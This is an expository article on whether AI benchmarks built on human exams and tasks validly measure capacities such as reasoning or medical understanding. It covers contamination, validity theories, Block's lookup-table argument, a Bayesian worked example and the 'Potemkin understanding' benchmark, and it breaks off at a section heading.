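# Construct Validity of AI Benchmarks Built on Human Tasks

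## What benchmarks are and what their scores are taken to show

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems and track their progress. Many benchmarks borrow human tasks, such as school and professional exams, puzzles, psychological questionnaires and paid work. A person's success at these tasks is usually a fair sign of some wider ability. Whether an AI system's success is a sign of the same ability is a question of construct validity. This term from psychological testing refers to the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of what the test is meant to measure.

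MedQA, for example, is a benchmark of questions in the style of the United States medical licensing examination. OpenAI's Codex model answered 60.2% of them correctly in 2022, while the best model in *From Small to Large* (2026) answered 94.7%. The four systems in *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) scored between 92% and 99%. It is easy to conclude from scores like these that the model understands medicine.

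For that step to hold, the model has to do about as well on new questions of the same kind, which it may not if it was trained on these questions or close copies. The questions also have to cover a fair part of what understanding medicine involves, and a written examination leaves out some of it, such as taking a history from a confused patient. The score shouldn't depend much on anything unrelated to medicine, such as a pattern in how examiners word the right option. Finally, the connection between examination and practice has to hold for a language model. In human candidates, it rests partly on the fact that someone who can answer these questions has normally spent years in lectures and on wards, and has learned a good deal that the examination doesn't test. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that a test with high validity for people may lack it outside the population it was designed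 for. Psychologists study a precise version of this problem under the name measurement invariance.

Other medical results suggest some caution. PubMedQA contains questions about the abstracts of medical research papers. The best score on it in *From Small to Large* was 81.6%, against 81.2% for GPT-4 in 2023, so PubMedQA scores barely rose while MedQA scores came close to the maximum. The models may have improved less at medicine than MedQA suggests, or PubMedQA's answer key may contain enough disputed answers to hold every score down. Three of the four open models in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) would have ranked among the first few thousand candidates for hospital training places in Spain, high enough to choose almost any specialty. The study nevertheless concludes that such a score "hides substantial weaknesses".

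### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network that takes text, cut into words or pieces of words called tokens, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often many billions of numbers, to make the token that actually came next more probable. It does this by lowering the average of −log p(next token | tokens so far) over a very large collection of text, much of it written by people. This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If a user gives it an exam question, it may answer the question or write another one.

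Developers then train the model to follow instructions. They show it examples of good replies and use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores come from human ratings or from another model. To make a reasoning model, developers add training that rewards correct final answers, often on mathematics and programming problems that software can check, and the model learns to write out intermediate steps before it answers. During a test, the model runs inside a harness, which is the software, instructions and tools it is tested with. The same model can score differently in different harnesses.

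The training text includes textbooks, past exam papers, answer keys and forum threads where students argue over the answers. A network can get better at predicting this text by acquiring a capacity, which here means whatever lets a system do well across the whole range of situations that a word such as "reasoning" covers. It can also get better through reproduction, which means recalling or imitating human text to produce the outputs that normally show a capacity, without having it. A right answer to a familiar question could come from either, or from a mixture of both.

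### What a benchmark consists of

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric, which a research community adopts as a shared way of comparing methods. Questions of validity need a slightly fuller description that covers the construct (the attribute the benchmark should measure, which nobody can observe directly), the items (the individual questions or tasks), the scoring rule, and the claim somebody makes based on the scores.

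In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examine GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark. Its construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its items are grade-school word problems with short answers, and an answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the key. They judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions. They are more cautious about treating it as a measure of "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and the score doesn't separate these skills.

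Psychologists recognise two standard threats to construct validity: construct underrepresentation, where a test covers too little of its construct, and construct irrelevance, where something outside the construct affects the score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) notes that an irrelevant factor can help or hinder performance, which makes it hard to detect. Low scores can therefore be as misleading as high ones.

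Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's items or solutions in a model's training data, is the best-known way for a score to come out too high. The average score on a benchmark estimates the average score on all questions from the same source if the test items are independent of the model, randomly sampled from that source, and numerous enough. Contamination breaks the first condition. Bean and colleagues consider it likely even when developers act in good faith.

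Scores can be too low because of an auxiliary demand, something an item requires besides the capacity under test, such as proficiency in a particular language. MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), is a collection of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, a system called Clef-flash scored 99% on MMLU's medical questions and 79% on the same category in Yoruba. If the construct is medical knowledge, much of that gap probably has little to do with medicine. A required answer format can also lower scores, and 21.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed impose one.

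Researchers often try to separate capacity from reproduction by altering known items so that stored answers or surface cues no longer give the right response. For example, if the stored answer to a medical question is penicillin, adding that the patient has a severe penicillin allergy makes that answer wrong but makes the question hardly any harder for a competent doctor. Comparing performance on the original and altered items is fair only if the change doesn't introduce an auxiliary demand.

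### Evidence of validity

Content evidence concerns how well the items cover the construct. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark made only of AIME problems would not predict how models handle larger numbers.

Convergent evidence comes from agreement between tests of the same construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that scores on benchmarks of mathematical reasoning, such as MATH, FrontierMath and MathBench, should converge to some degree if the benchmarks measure the same thing.

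Discriminant evidence shows that scores correlate less with tests of other constructs than with tests of the same construct. In one item from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that model rankings by BBQ accuracy match rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than they match rankings on other bias benchmarks.

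Criterion evidence relates the score to something that matters outside the test. For MedQA, this could mean checking whether models with higher scores are more useful to doctors in practice. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) singles out the predictive form, in which the score must predict performance after deployment.

The BBQ result comes from a much larger study, in which Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight because of saturation or formatting problems, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. Reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with one another. The researchers then used a statistical model in which the chance of a right answer depends on the AI model's ability and the item's difficulty. They tested whether estimating each AI model's ability separately for two benchmarks predicted unseen answers better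 than using one shared estimate. When one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, separate estimates improved prediction by 0.011 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The improvement was 0.062 when one benchmark tested refusal of harmful requests and the other wrongful refusal of harmless ones, so the method can detect a difference between constructs.

Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format also predicted similar rankings better than a shared construct did. As Desai and colleagues acknowledge, the analysis doesn't correct for some models being stronger than others at nearly everything, so it doesn't establish that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a language model. Even so, a model's rank on these reasoning benchmarks isn't enough to show that it reasons well, as opposed to knowing a lot.

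### How often benchmark makers supply the evidence

Bean and colleagues published the fullest survey of benchmarking practice in November 2025. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, dating from 2018 to 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. They used GPT-4o mini to screen out papers that did not mainly present a new benchmark for text or images, which left 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. The sample mostly excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

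Of the 445 papers, 78.2% define what they set out to measure, and the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) present some evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most of the papers can't tell whether a two-point gap between models is more than noise. Convenience also influenced the choice of items, with 12.3% of the benchmarks drawing only on readily accessible datasets and another 27.0% drawing on them in part.

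These percentages are less exact than they look because reviewers often disagreed. Two reviewers independently coded each of 46 papers, and on average they agreed on 68.1% of the judgments. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.524, which is moderate on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The corrected figure was only 0.073, barely above chance, for whether a paper defines its construct. It was 0.317 for whether a definition is contested and 0.305 for whether a paper assesses its own benchmark's validity. The appendix also lists 225 contested definitions and 203 agreed ones, which would make the contested share slightly more than half.

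Criterion evidence looks scarcer than the main text implies. The main text gives 31.2% as the share of papers that compare their results with a more realistic setting, but that figure seems to combine two counts from the appendix. Only 23 benchmarks had authors who made such a comparison, and the reviewers considered another 119 already realistic.

The number of constructs that benchmarks are meant to measure has grown. *RepBench* (2026) extracted the stated measurement targets from 13,427 benchmark papers and counted 9,576 after removing duplicates.

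### From accuracy on a task to intelligence

Benchmarks began in the 1960s and 1970s as programs that buyers ran on several computers to decide which to purchase. In the 1980s, after years of grand promises from AI researchers, the American defence research agency DARPA backed what became known as the Common Task Framework. Competitors received the same training data for a narrow problem, such as speech recognition, and a referee scored their systems on data they had not seen. MNIST, a benchmark from 1998, followed the same pattern, with systems identifying handwritten digits in small images. Their accuracy was taken to show how well they read digits and little else.

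The claims widened as the datasets grew. ImageNet, from 2009, came to serve as a measure of progress in computer vision as a whole. Error rates in its yearly challenge fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and one of its creators later described the project as an attempt to map "the entire world of objects". Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined a range of language tasks into one benchmark and called it General Language Understanding Evaluation (*GLUE*). They reasoned that people who know a language can use it for any task, so a system that carries knowledge from one task to another shows some kind of generality. Raji and colleagues grant that this tests a particular kind of generalisation. But they object that the tasks in such collections were chosen for convenience rather than derived from a theory of language or vision, and that no finite dataset can represent general ability.

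*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* then applied the word "understanding" to a multiple-choice exam. A year earlier, Chollet (2019) had proposed a measure of "intelligence". *On the Measure of Intelligence* argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, since developers can raise skill with enough training data, and offered a set of puzzles called ARC to measure the ability to deal with new problems. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) used a theory of human cognitive abilities to give models an "AGI Score" from 0% to 100%, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, which its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes as a synthesis of "overall language model intelligence". Version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine evaluations, many of them office, coding and science tasks.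 The company says that the index has limitations and may not suit every use.

Freiesleben and Zezulka see an irony here, since AI researchers adopted benchmarks partly to avoid claims about general intelligence. The broader claims can still be right, but they need more evidence, as some of the people making them say. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten faculties, including reasoning, memory and social cognition. They want private test items that isolate each faculty, and scores from a representative sample of adults who take the same tests under the same conditions. They don't think existing benchmarks are good enough for this, partly because many of the best ones are public and so open to contamination.

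## When a score supports a claim about a capacity

Suppose a company reports that its language model scored 90% on a reasoning benchmark and concludes that the model reasons well. Whether the score supports that conclusion depends partly on what makes a test valid, and psychologists have given three main answers to that question since the 1950s. It also depends on what it means for a system to have a capacity, which philosophers debated long before language models existed.

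### Three accounts of validity

The oldest account comes from Cronbach and Meehl (1955). *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* treats a construct as an attribute that psychologists postulate in people and expect to show up in test performance. A construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network" of laws, some connecting it to observable behaviour and others to further constructs. The laws can be probabilistic, but at least some must involve things that can be observed.

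Their illustration is a test called X. Students with higher scores on X sweat more from the palms when told they have failed a psychology exam, with a correlation of 0.50 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Proneness to anxiety could explain this, but so could academic ambition. Scores on X also correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers think he is. They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition as the explanation. To validate the company's benchmark in this way, someone would have to say which other abilities should correlate with reasoning and which shouldn't, and then test many models on all of them.

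Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how valid a test is, not just declare it valid, and they showed how to put rough limits on the estimate. Suppose psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, then 0.60², or 36%, is a tentative lower limit for the share that reflects creativity. The true share therefore seems to lie between 36% and 84%. Anyone who defined reasoning as independent of knowledge could make the same calculation for a reasoning benchmark. The result would probably be discouraging, because Desai and colleagues found that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks correlate strongly.

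Samuel Messick in 1989, and Michael Kane after him, moved the question from the test to the conclusion that somebody draws from it. On their account the same test can support one interpretation or use and fail to support another. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who apply Kane's version to machine learning, write the idea as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, and I for the inference. The scores and the assumptions together have to imply the conclusion. A researcher states the intended conclusion, lists the assumptions it needs, gathers evidence for and against each, and then cuts the conclusion down to what the evidence supports.

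If the company also recommended its model for filling in tax forms, it would need further assumptions and evidence to support that recommendation. Conclusions from low scores also require assumptions and evidence. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how young people's lives would turn out, all the models did poorly, and some researchers asked whether life outcomes are fundamentally unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that concluding they are unpredictable requires ruling out other explanations, such as too small a sample or important facts missing from the data.

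In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a simpler definition, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. For the company's benchmark, this means that reasoning ability has to exist in language models, and that having more of it has to cause a model to score higher. Scores alone can't establish this, so researchers would need to find the mechanism inside the network, or change it and see whether the scores change.

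Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a hidden attribute may explain why people's scores differ without explaining how any one person produces answers. To claim that it does both, researchers have to model what happens within the individual. A leaderboard likewise compares test-takers with one another. A common factor behind the scores of fifty language models might be little more than the amount of computing used to train them, and needn't correspond to a reasoning process in any of them.

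### Freiesleben's case for networks

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that research on language models should start from Cronbach and Meehl. Freiesleben considers Borsboom's account too demanding because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, and researchers who look inside networks have mainly found narrow mechanisms, such as those for addition or for facts about Paris. Researchers who stopped speaking of capacities until someone found the right mechanism would lose a useful way of describing and predicting what models do.

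Critics of Messick and Kane say their method is good for checking the steps from a score to a conclusion but does little to define reasoning. Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network.

For reasoning, Freiesleben borrows a network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported hierarchy of human cognitive abilities. Its lowest level is narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 or completing a syllogism. Broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory are one level up, and a single general factor is at the top. A benchmark maker would build a test for each task, check that independently made tests of the same task agree, and use a weighted average of the task scores as the reasoning score. Across many models, that score should rise with scores for working memory and be unrelated to scores for emotional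 intelligence. If these patterns don't appear, either the tests or the network could be wrong, and the data alone can't show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature.

This plan is more practical with AI models than with people, because a laboratory can easily run one more benchmark on the same model, while few people will sit dozens of tests. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to use networks to quantify validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

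Freiesleben quotes Borsboom's objection that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". If a group of models differed mainly in how many published tests they had memorised, the ones that had memorised more would score higher on both reasoning and working memory, as the network predicts, without reasoning any better. Their scores for emotional intelligence would probably be higher too, which would alert the researchers to a problem but not to its cause. Freiesleben answers that any real causal structure will produce correlations, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition. Even if there is no such structure, a good fit partly justifies describing models in the vocabulary of human psychology.

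That answer weakens the claim considerably, because a system can meet a necessary condition for a capacity without having the capacity. It also assumes that the network is correct. Freiesleben mentions studies suggesting that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. The tests may be bad or, as Freiesleben allows, the two abilities may be less closely related in language models than in people.

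A follower of Kane would object that people rarely want to know about reasoning for its own sake. A firm choosing a model to fill in tax forms needs evidence of how well it fills in tax forms. Freiesleben agrees that such a firm should check how well the score predicts that work, and expects proponents of the network account to borrow from Kane's tradition when they consider the legal and ethical implications of scores. Firms already choose models partly by their scores, so there is little reason to put off that borrowing.

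The accounts can work together. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe accounts like Borsboom's as definitions of validity and accounts like Kane's as methods for finding out whether an inference is valid. A network can supply the meaning of the construct. But to tell capacity from reproduction, researchers have to ask, as Borsboom does, whether the attribute or something else produced the scores.

### Block's table

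The philosopher Ned Block thought that something other than intelligence could, in principle, produce any intelligent behaviour. In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block attacked a definition of intelligence derived from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Under this definition, intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies in a conversation, whatever the other party types. Block used "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, not the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another.

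A typist can type only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagined a very large team of programmers who list every string that reads as a conversation in which one party replies sensibly, as his Aunt Bertha might, and store the list in a machine. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge then types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It can carry on for an hour whatever the judge types, so it meets the definition. Yet Block said it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply in advance.

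Nobody could build this machine. Block assumes there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, a figure he admits is arbitrary. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. But Block argues that a machine only has to be logically possible to refute a definition.

That reply is enough against a definition, but it gives no reason to think any real language model works like this. But benchmarks are much easier to store than conversations. A thousand fixed questions need a table of only a thousand lines, which takes up very little of a large model's memory. Block also suggested a more practical hybrid to match most people in a Turing test, which combines a fairly small store of conversations with a bag of tricks for everything else. Critics of benchmarks who suspect a model of reproduction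 have something closer to this hybrid in mind.

A model's answers don't merely reflect human intelligence just because it was trained on human text. Block rejected the objection that any intelligent machine would merely display the intelligence of its makers. He argued that a machine given general methods of learning and problem solving would have its own intelligence, just as a child does however much the parents contributed. A performance is misleading when it passes on someone else's solution, as when a man wins admiration for playing two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

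*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) draws a similar distinction for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. Behaviour matching means that a model infers the same mental states from someone's actions as a person would, and computation matching means that it uses the same computation to infer them. Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement about theory of mind in language models comes from mixing the two. Researchers who report that models have theory of mind mostly rely on matching answers, while those who deny it mostly use altered test items to argue that the computation differs from the human one.

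A subject can pass a test without having the capacity the test is meant to measure. In the mirror test, for example, an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror, and touching its own forehead counts as a sign that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this wouldn't show that it recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children.

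Hu and colleagues prefer computation matching for evaluation, partly because no list of tests could cover every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. But computation matching would be too strict as a general condition for having a capacity. A computer multiplies in binary, which almost no person does, but its method is still general, so it would be odd to say that it can't multiply.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give a definition that requires neither kind of matching. In their own crude summary, a model has a capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". This definition suits cases that a raw score handles badly. A base model that continues an exam question with another exam question hasn't tried to answer it, so its score of zero is little evidence of what it could do, and a lucky guess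 isn't reliable success. But if success in conversation means only giving sensible replies, Block's machine has that capability. Harding and Sharadin wanted an account that helps people evaluate and compare models, and a complete table would be as useful as a person for an hour's conversation. Whether there is any thought behind the replies is a further question.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished competence, the knowledge or ability a system has, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a nervous student can fail despite knowing the material. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction so that it doesn't presuppose human knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of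 success on a task. Competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under fair testing conditions, where nothing unrelated gets in the way and the system doesn't succeed by luck.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who study language models infer incompetence from failure but don't infer competence from success. This is too sweeping, because developers and benchmark makers often infer capacities from high scores. But Millière and Rathkopf identify two real errors, and both lead people to underrate models.

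Millière and Rathkopf use the term auxiliary oversight for overlooking that a failure may come from something other than a lack of the competence under test. In a 2024 experiment, Hu and Frank tested whether language models distinguish "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence is better, and requiring the reply 1 or 2, often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. The question requires an explicit judgment about grammar as well as sensitivity to grammar. In an earlier comparison, people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen gave models a few worked examples, they did as well as people or better.

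Besides facing auxiliary demands, a model may have too little room to compute, like a student who must do long division without paper, and then solve the same problem once it can write out more intermediate steps. Two processes inside the model may also interfere with each other. Small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, can develop a general method and still give wrong answers to new sums, because answers memorised earlier in training interfere until further training removes them. Such a network has the capacity, but its reproduction of memorised answers lowers its score.

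This defence could excuse any failure, so it needs limits. Millière and Rathkopf require that an auxiliary demand lower performance and be conceptually separate from the competence in question. Anyone who blames a low score on such a demand should therefore be able to remove the demand and show that the score rises.

The other error, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is to assume that a model's success lacks generality whenever the model reaches its answers by a method that people don't use. A model that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person has ever added that way.

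### Whether the charge of chauvinism answers Block

Block denied that a machine is intelligent if it only looks up replies that somebody else composed, but his argument does not exclude other ways of producing replies. He anticipated the charge of chauvinism. He imagined Martians who behave just as people do, publish in human journals and enjoy human films, but have very different psychological mechanisms. He wrote that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism".

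Millière and Rathkopf (2024) wrote in the preprint of their paper that a model with a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't apply what it had stored to new cases. The published version omits this passage. Their reason works against any table that someone could actually build, since a tester will eventually ask for a sum that isn't in it. But Block's table contains a reply to everything that anyone could type within the hour, so if competence requires only generality, his machine is competent at conversation. It even has a capacity, if that means whatever lets a system do well across the whole range of relevant situations. A critic who finds this absurd has to add a condition about the process itself, which concedes Block's argument.

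Block describes another machine in the same paper, which works out what a person would type by calculating the paths of all the particles in that person's body. It stores no replies and handles new questions as well as the person does. Block thought that this machine wasn't intelligent either, but he offered this as an opinion that would take some discussion to defend. The charge of chauvinism is stronger here, because he can't object that someone thought of the answers beforehand.

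The dispute leaves people who test AI systems with much to agree on. They have reason to dismiss a model's success if it retrieved a stored answer, but not just because its method is unfamiliar. Only a complete table of answers would be impossible to detect from behaviour, and nobody can build one. A partial table will fail on some items, so testers can learn something by looking for items it doesn't contain.

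### A worked example with invented numbers

A short calculation shows how much a pass can be worth. All the numbers in it are invented, and it treats a capacity as something that a system either has or lacks, which is a simplification. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result with the capacity ÷ chance of the result without it)

Passing a test item can be much weaker evidence of a capacity in a language model than in a child. For example, if a child who has the capacity passes the item with probability 0.9 and a child who lacks it passes with probability 0.05, a pass raises the odds that the child has it from 1 to 1 to 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18 to 1, or about 95%. A language model that has read many similar tests might also pass with probability 0.9 if it has the capacity, but with probability 0.6 if it lacks it, because it may recall the answer or a similar one.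 Starting from the same even odds, a pass then raises the odds to only 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

A tester might then try an altered item, which a model passes with probability 0.85 if it has the capacity and 0.1 if it doesn't. A pass multiplies the odds that the model has the capacity by 8.5, to 12.75 to 1, or a probability of about 93%. The table gives these results and some less favourable cases. In the rows about altered items, the model has already passed the original.

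| Result | Chance with the capacity | Chance without it | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child passes the original item | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 to 1 |
| Model passes the original item | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Model passes the altered item, results independent | 0.85 | 0.1 | 12.75 to 1 |
| Model passes the altered item, passes overlap fully | 0.85 | 0.167 | 7.65 to 1 |
| Model passes the altered item after training on it | 0.85 | 0.5 | 2.55 to 1 |
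| Model fails the altered item | 0.15 | 0.9 | 1 to 4 |
| Model fails an altered item with an auxiliary demand | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 to 1 |

The figure of 12.75 depends on independence. Among models that lack the capacity, those that passed the original item must be no more likely than the others to pass the altered one, and the same must hold among models that have it. A shortcut that works on both items breaks this condition. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. If the tester changes the names and the rest of the plot but leaves the fork in the kitchen, the model can pass again for the same reason.

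If 0.1 is still the right pass rate on the altered item for all models that lack the capacity, losing independence can weaken the evidence only so far. Of the models that lack the capacity but passed the original, at most 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.167, can also pass the altered item, so the odds are still at least 7.65 to 1. Often, though, whatever breaks independence also makes 0.1 too low. Hu and colleagues describe "training away", in which a developer keeps updating a model on published items that it failed. They compare this to adding each missed sum to a multiplication table, so that the model fails less often but never learns to multiply.

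Suppose that after such training, half of the models that passed the original item without the capacity also pass the altered one. The odds then reach only 2.55 to 1. If all of them pass it, the odds drop slightly, to 1.275 to 1, because a model with the capacity sometimes fails the altered item.

A failure can mislead in the same way. With the original numbers, a model that passes the familiar item and fails the altered one ends at odds of 4 to 1 against having the capacity. But altered items are often more complicated. Hu and colleagues mention longer texts, more characters to track and physical facts that the model must work into the story. If such demands cut a capable model's chance of passing from 0.85 to 0.4, a failure returns the odds to 1 to 1, and the tester has learned nothing from the two results together. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend adding control items that test the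 extra demands separately, and comparing models with people's measured scores on the same items instead of assuming that people would get them all right.

They also recommend testing openly available models, which stay fixed, so that testers can rule out updates made after the items became public. For models that developers keep changing, testers can use a distinction about coaching that Cronbach and Meehl credit to Gulliksen. If coaching improves a pupil's intellectual work at school as well as the test score, the improvement does not count against the test. If it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. After a developer has trained a model on altered items, testers can likewise check whether it has also improved at other tasks that need the capacity but share no wording or shortcuts with those items.

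## Defining a concept and using it

When a student defines a haiku as a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables, a teacher will usually assume that the student could also recognise one. Testers can check whether this assumption holds for a language model by asking it to define a concept and then use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built on this idea and explains formally why a few questions can be enough to test a person but not a model.

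### Why a short test can work for people

Mancoridis and colleagues start with all the texts that could bear on a concept, such as poems that may or may not be haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each text a 1 if it fits and a 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, f*, is correct. People misunderstand concepts in only a few, fairly predictable ways, so the set H of interpretations that people actually hold is small. A keystone is a minimal set S of texts for which

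if f is in H, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Anyone whose interpretation is in H and who judges every text in the keystone correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation.

Suppose, to simplify, that people hold only three readings of "haiku". The table shows which poems each reading accepts.

| Reading | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 4-6-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (correct) | yes | no | no |
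| Three lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | no | yes | no |
| Any three lines | yes | yes | yes |

Only the correct reading rejects the 5-8-5 poem, so one question about that poem is a complete test. But a model might accept 5-7-5 poems and also any three-line poem that mentions cherry blossom. It would reject a 5-8-5 poem about trains and pass the test, but it would call a 4-6-4 poem about cherry blossom a haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were only façades. A model has it if its interpretation agrees with f* on the whole keystone but differs from f* somewhere else.

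The paper states that a keystone is a valid test for models if L, the set of interpretations that language models can have, equals H. This is stricter than necessary, since the test also works if L is only a part of H. It doesn't matter if people make some mistakes that no model makes. Without such a condition, a model's exam score still predicts its scores on similar exams, but the model might do much worse at other tasks that need the same concepts.

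Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, offer some evidence on how far L and H overlap. They gave Llama and Qwen models 3,202 multiple-choice questions for which they knew how many students had chosen each option. When the models were wrong, they picked the students' most common wrong answer roughly 50% to 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. The models' mistakes therefore partly matched the students'. But good test writers choose wrong options that reflect students' misconceptions, so the models' answers could not reveal misreadings that students don't share.

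### The experiment

The benchmark covers 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme; 9 ideas from game theory, such as Pareto optimality; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, using a correct definition as the keystone. They judged 94.2% of the models' 224 definitions correct.

The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

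- In classification, they said whether an example was a true instance of the concept. Some examples came from recent poetry competitions and some from economics PhD students. For the biases, the models read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the answer key was the majority view of three psychologists.
- In generation, they wrote a new example that met extra conditions.
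- In editing, they changed an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then produced lines that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that they didn't.

The "potemkin rate" is the share of a model's answers that are wrong when the question is about a concept it defined correctly. For classification, where guessing gets 50% of answers right, the researchers doubled this share so that a rate of 1 means performance at chance. The published classification rate of 0.55 means 27.5% of the answers were wrong. They did not double the other two rates. The table gives the undoubled shares.

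| Model | Classification wrong | Generation wrong | Editing wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that the doubling makes the results look worse and makes them harder to interpret. The complaint is fair for classification, but the post halves all three columns, so it understates the failures in generation and editing.

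A definition might be too short a test, so Mancoridis and colleagues also simulated longer keystones, in which a model had to define the concept and classify several examples correctly. They then checked whether it could answer ten more questions about using the concept. Lengthening the keystone helped only modestly. But if a model had to get all ten questions right, the standard was strict. A model that answers each question correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others, gets all ten right only about 60% of the time.

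### Whether people show the same gap

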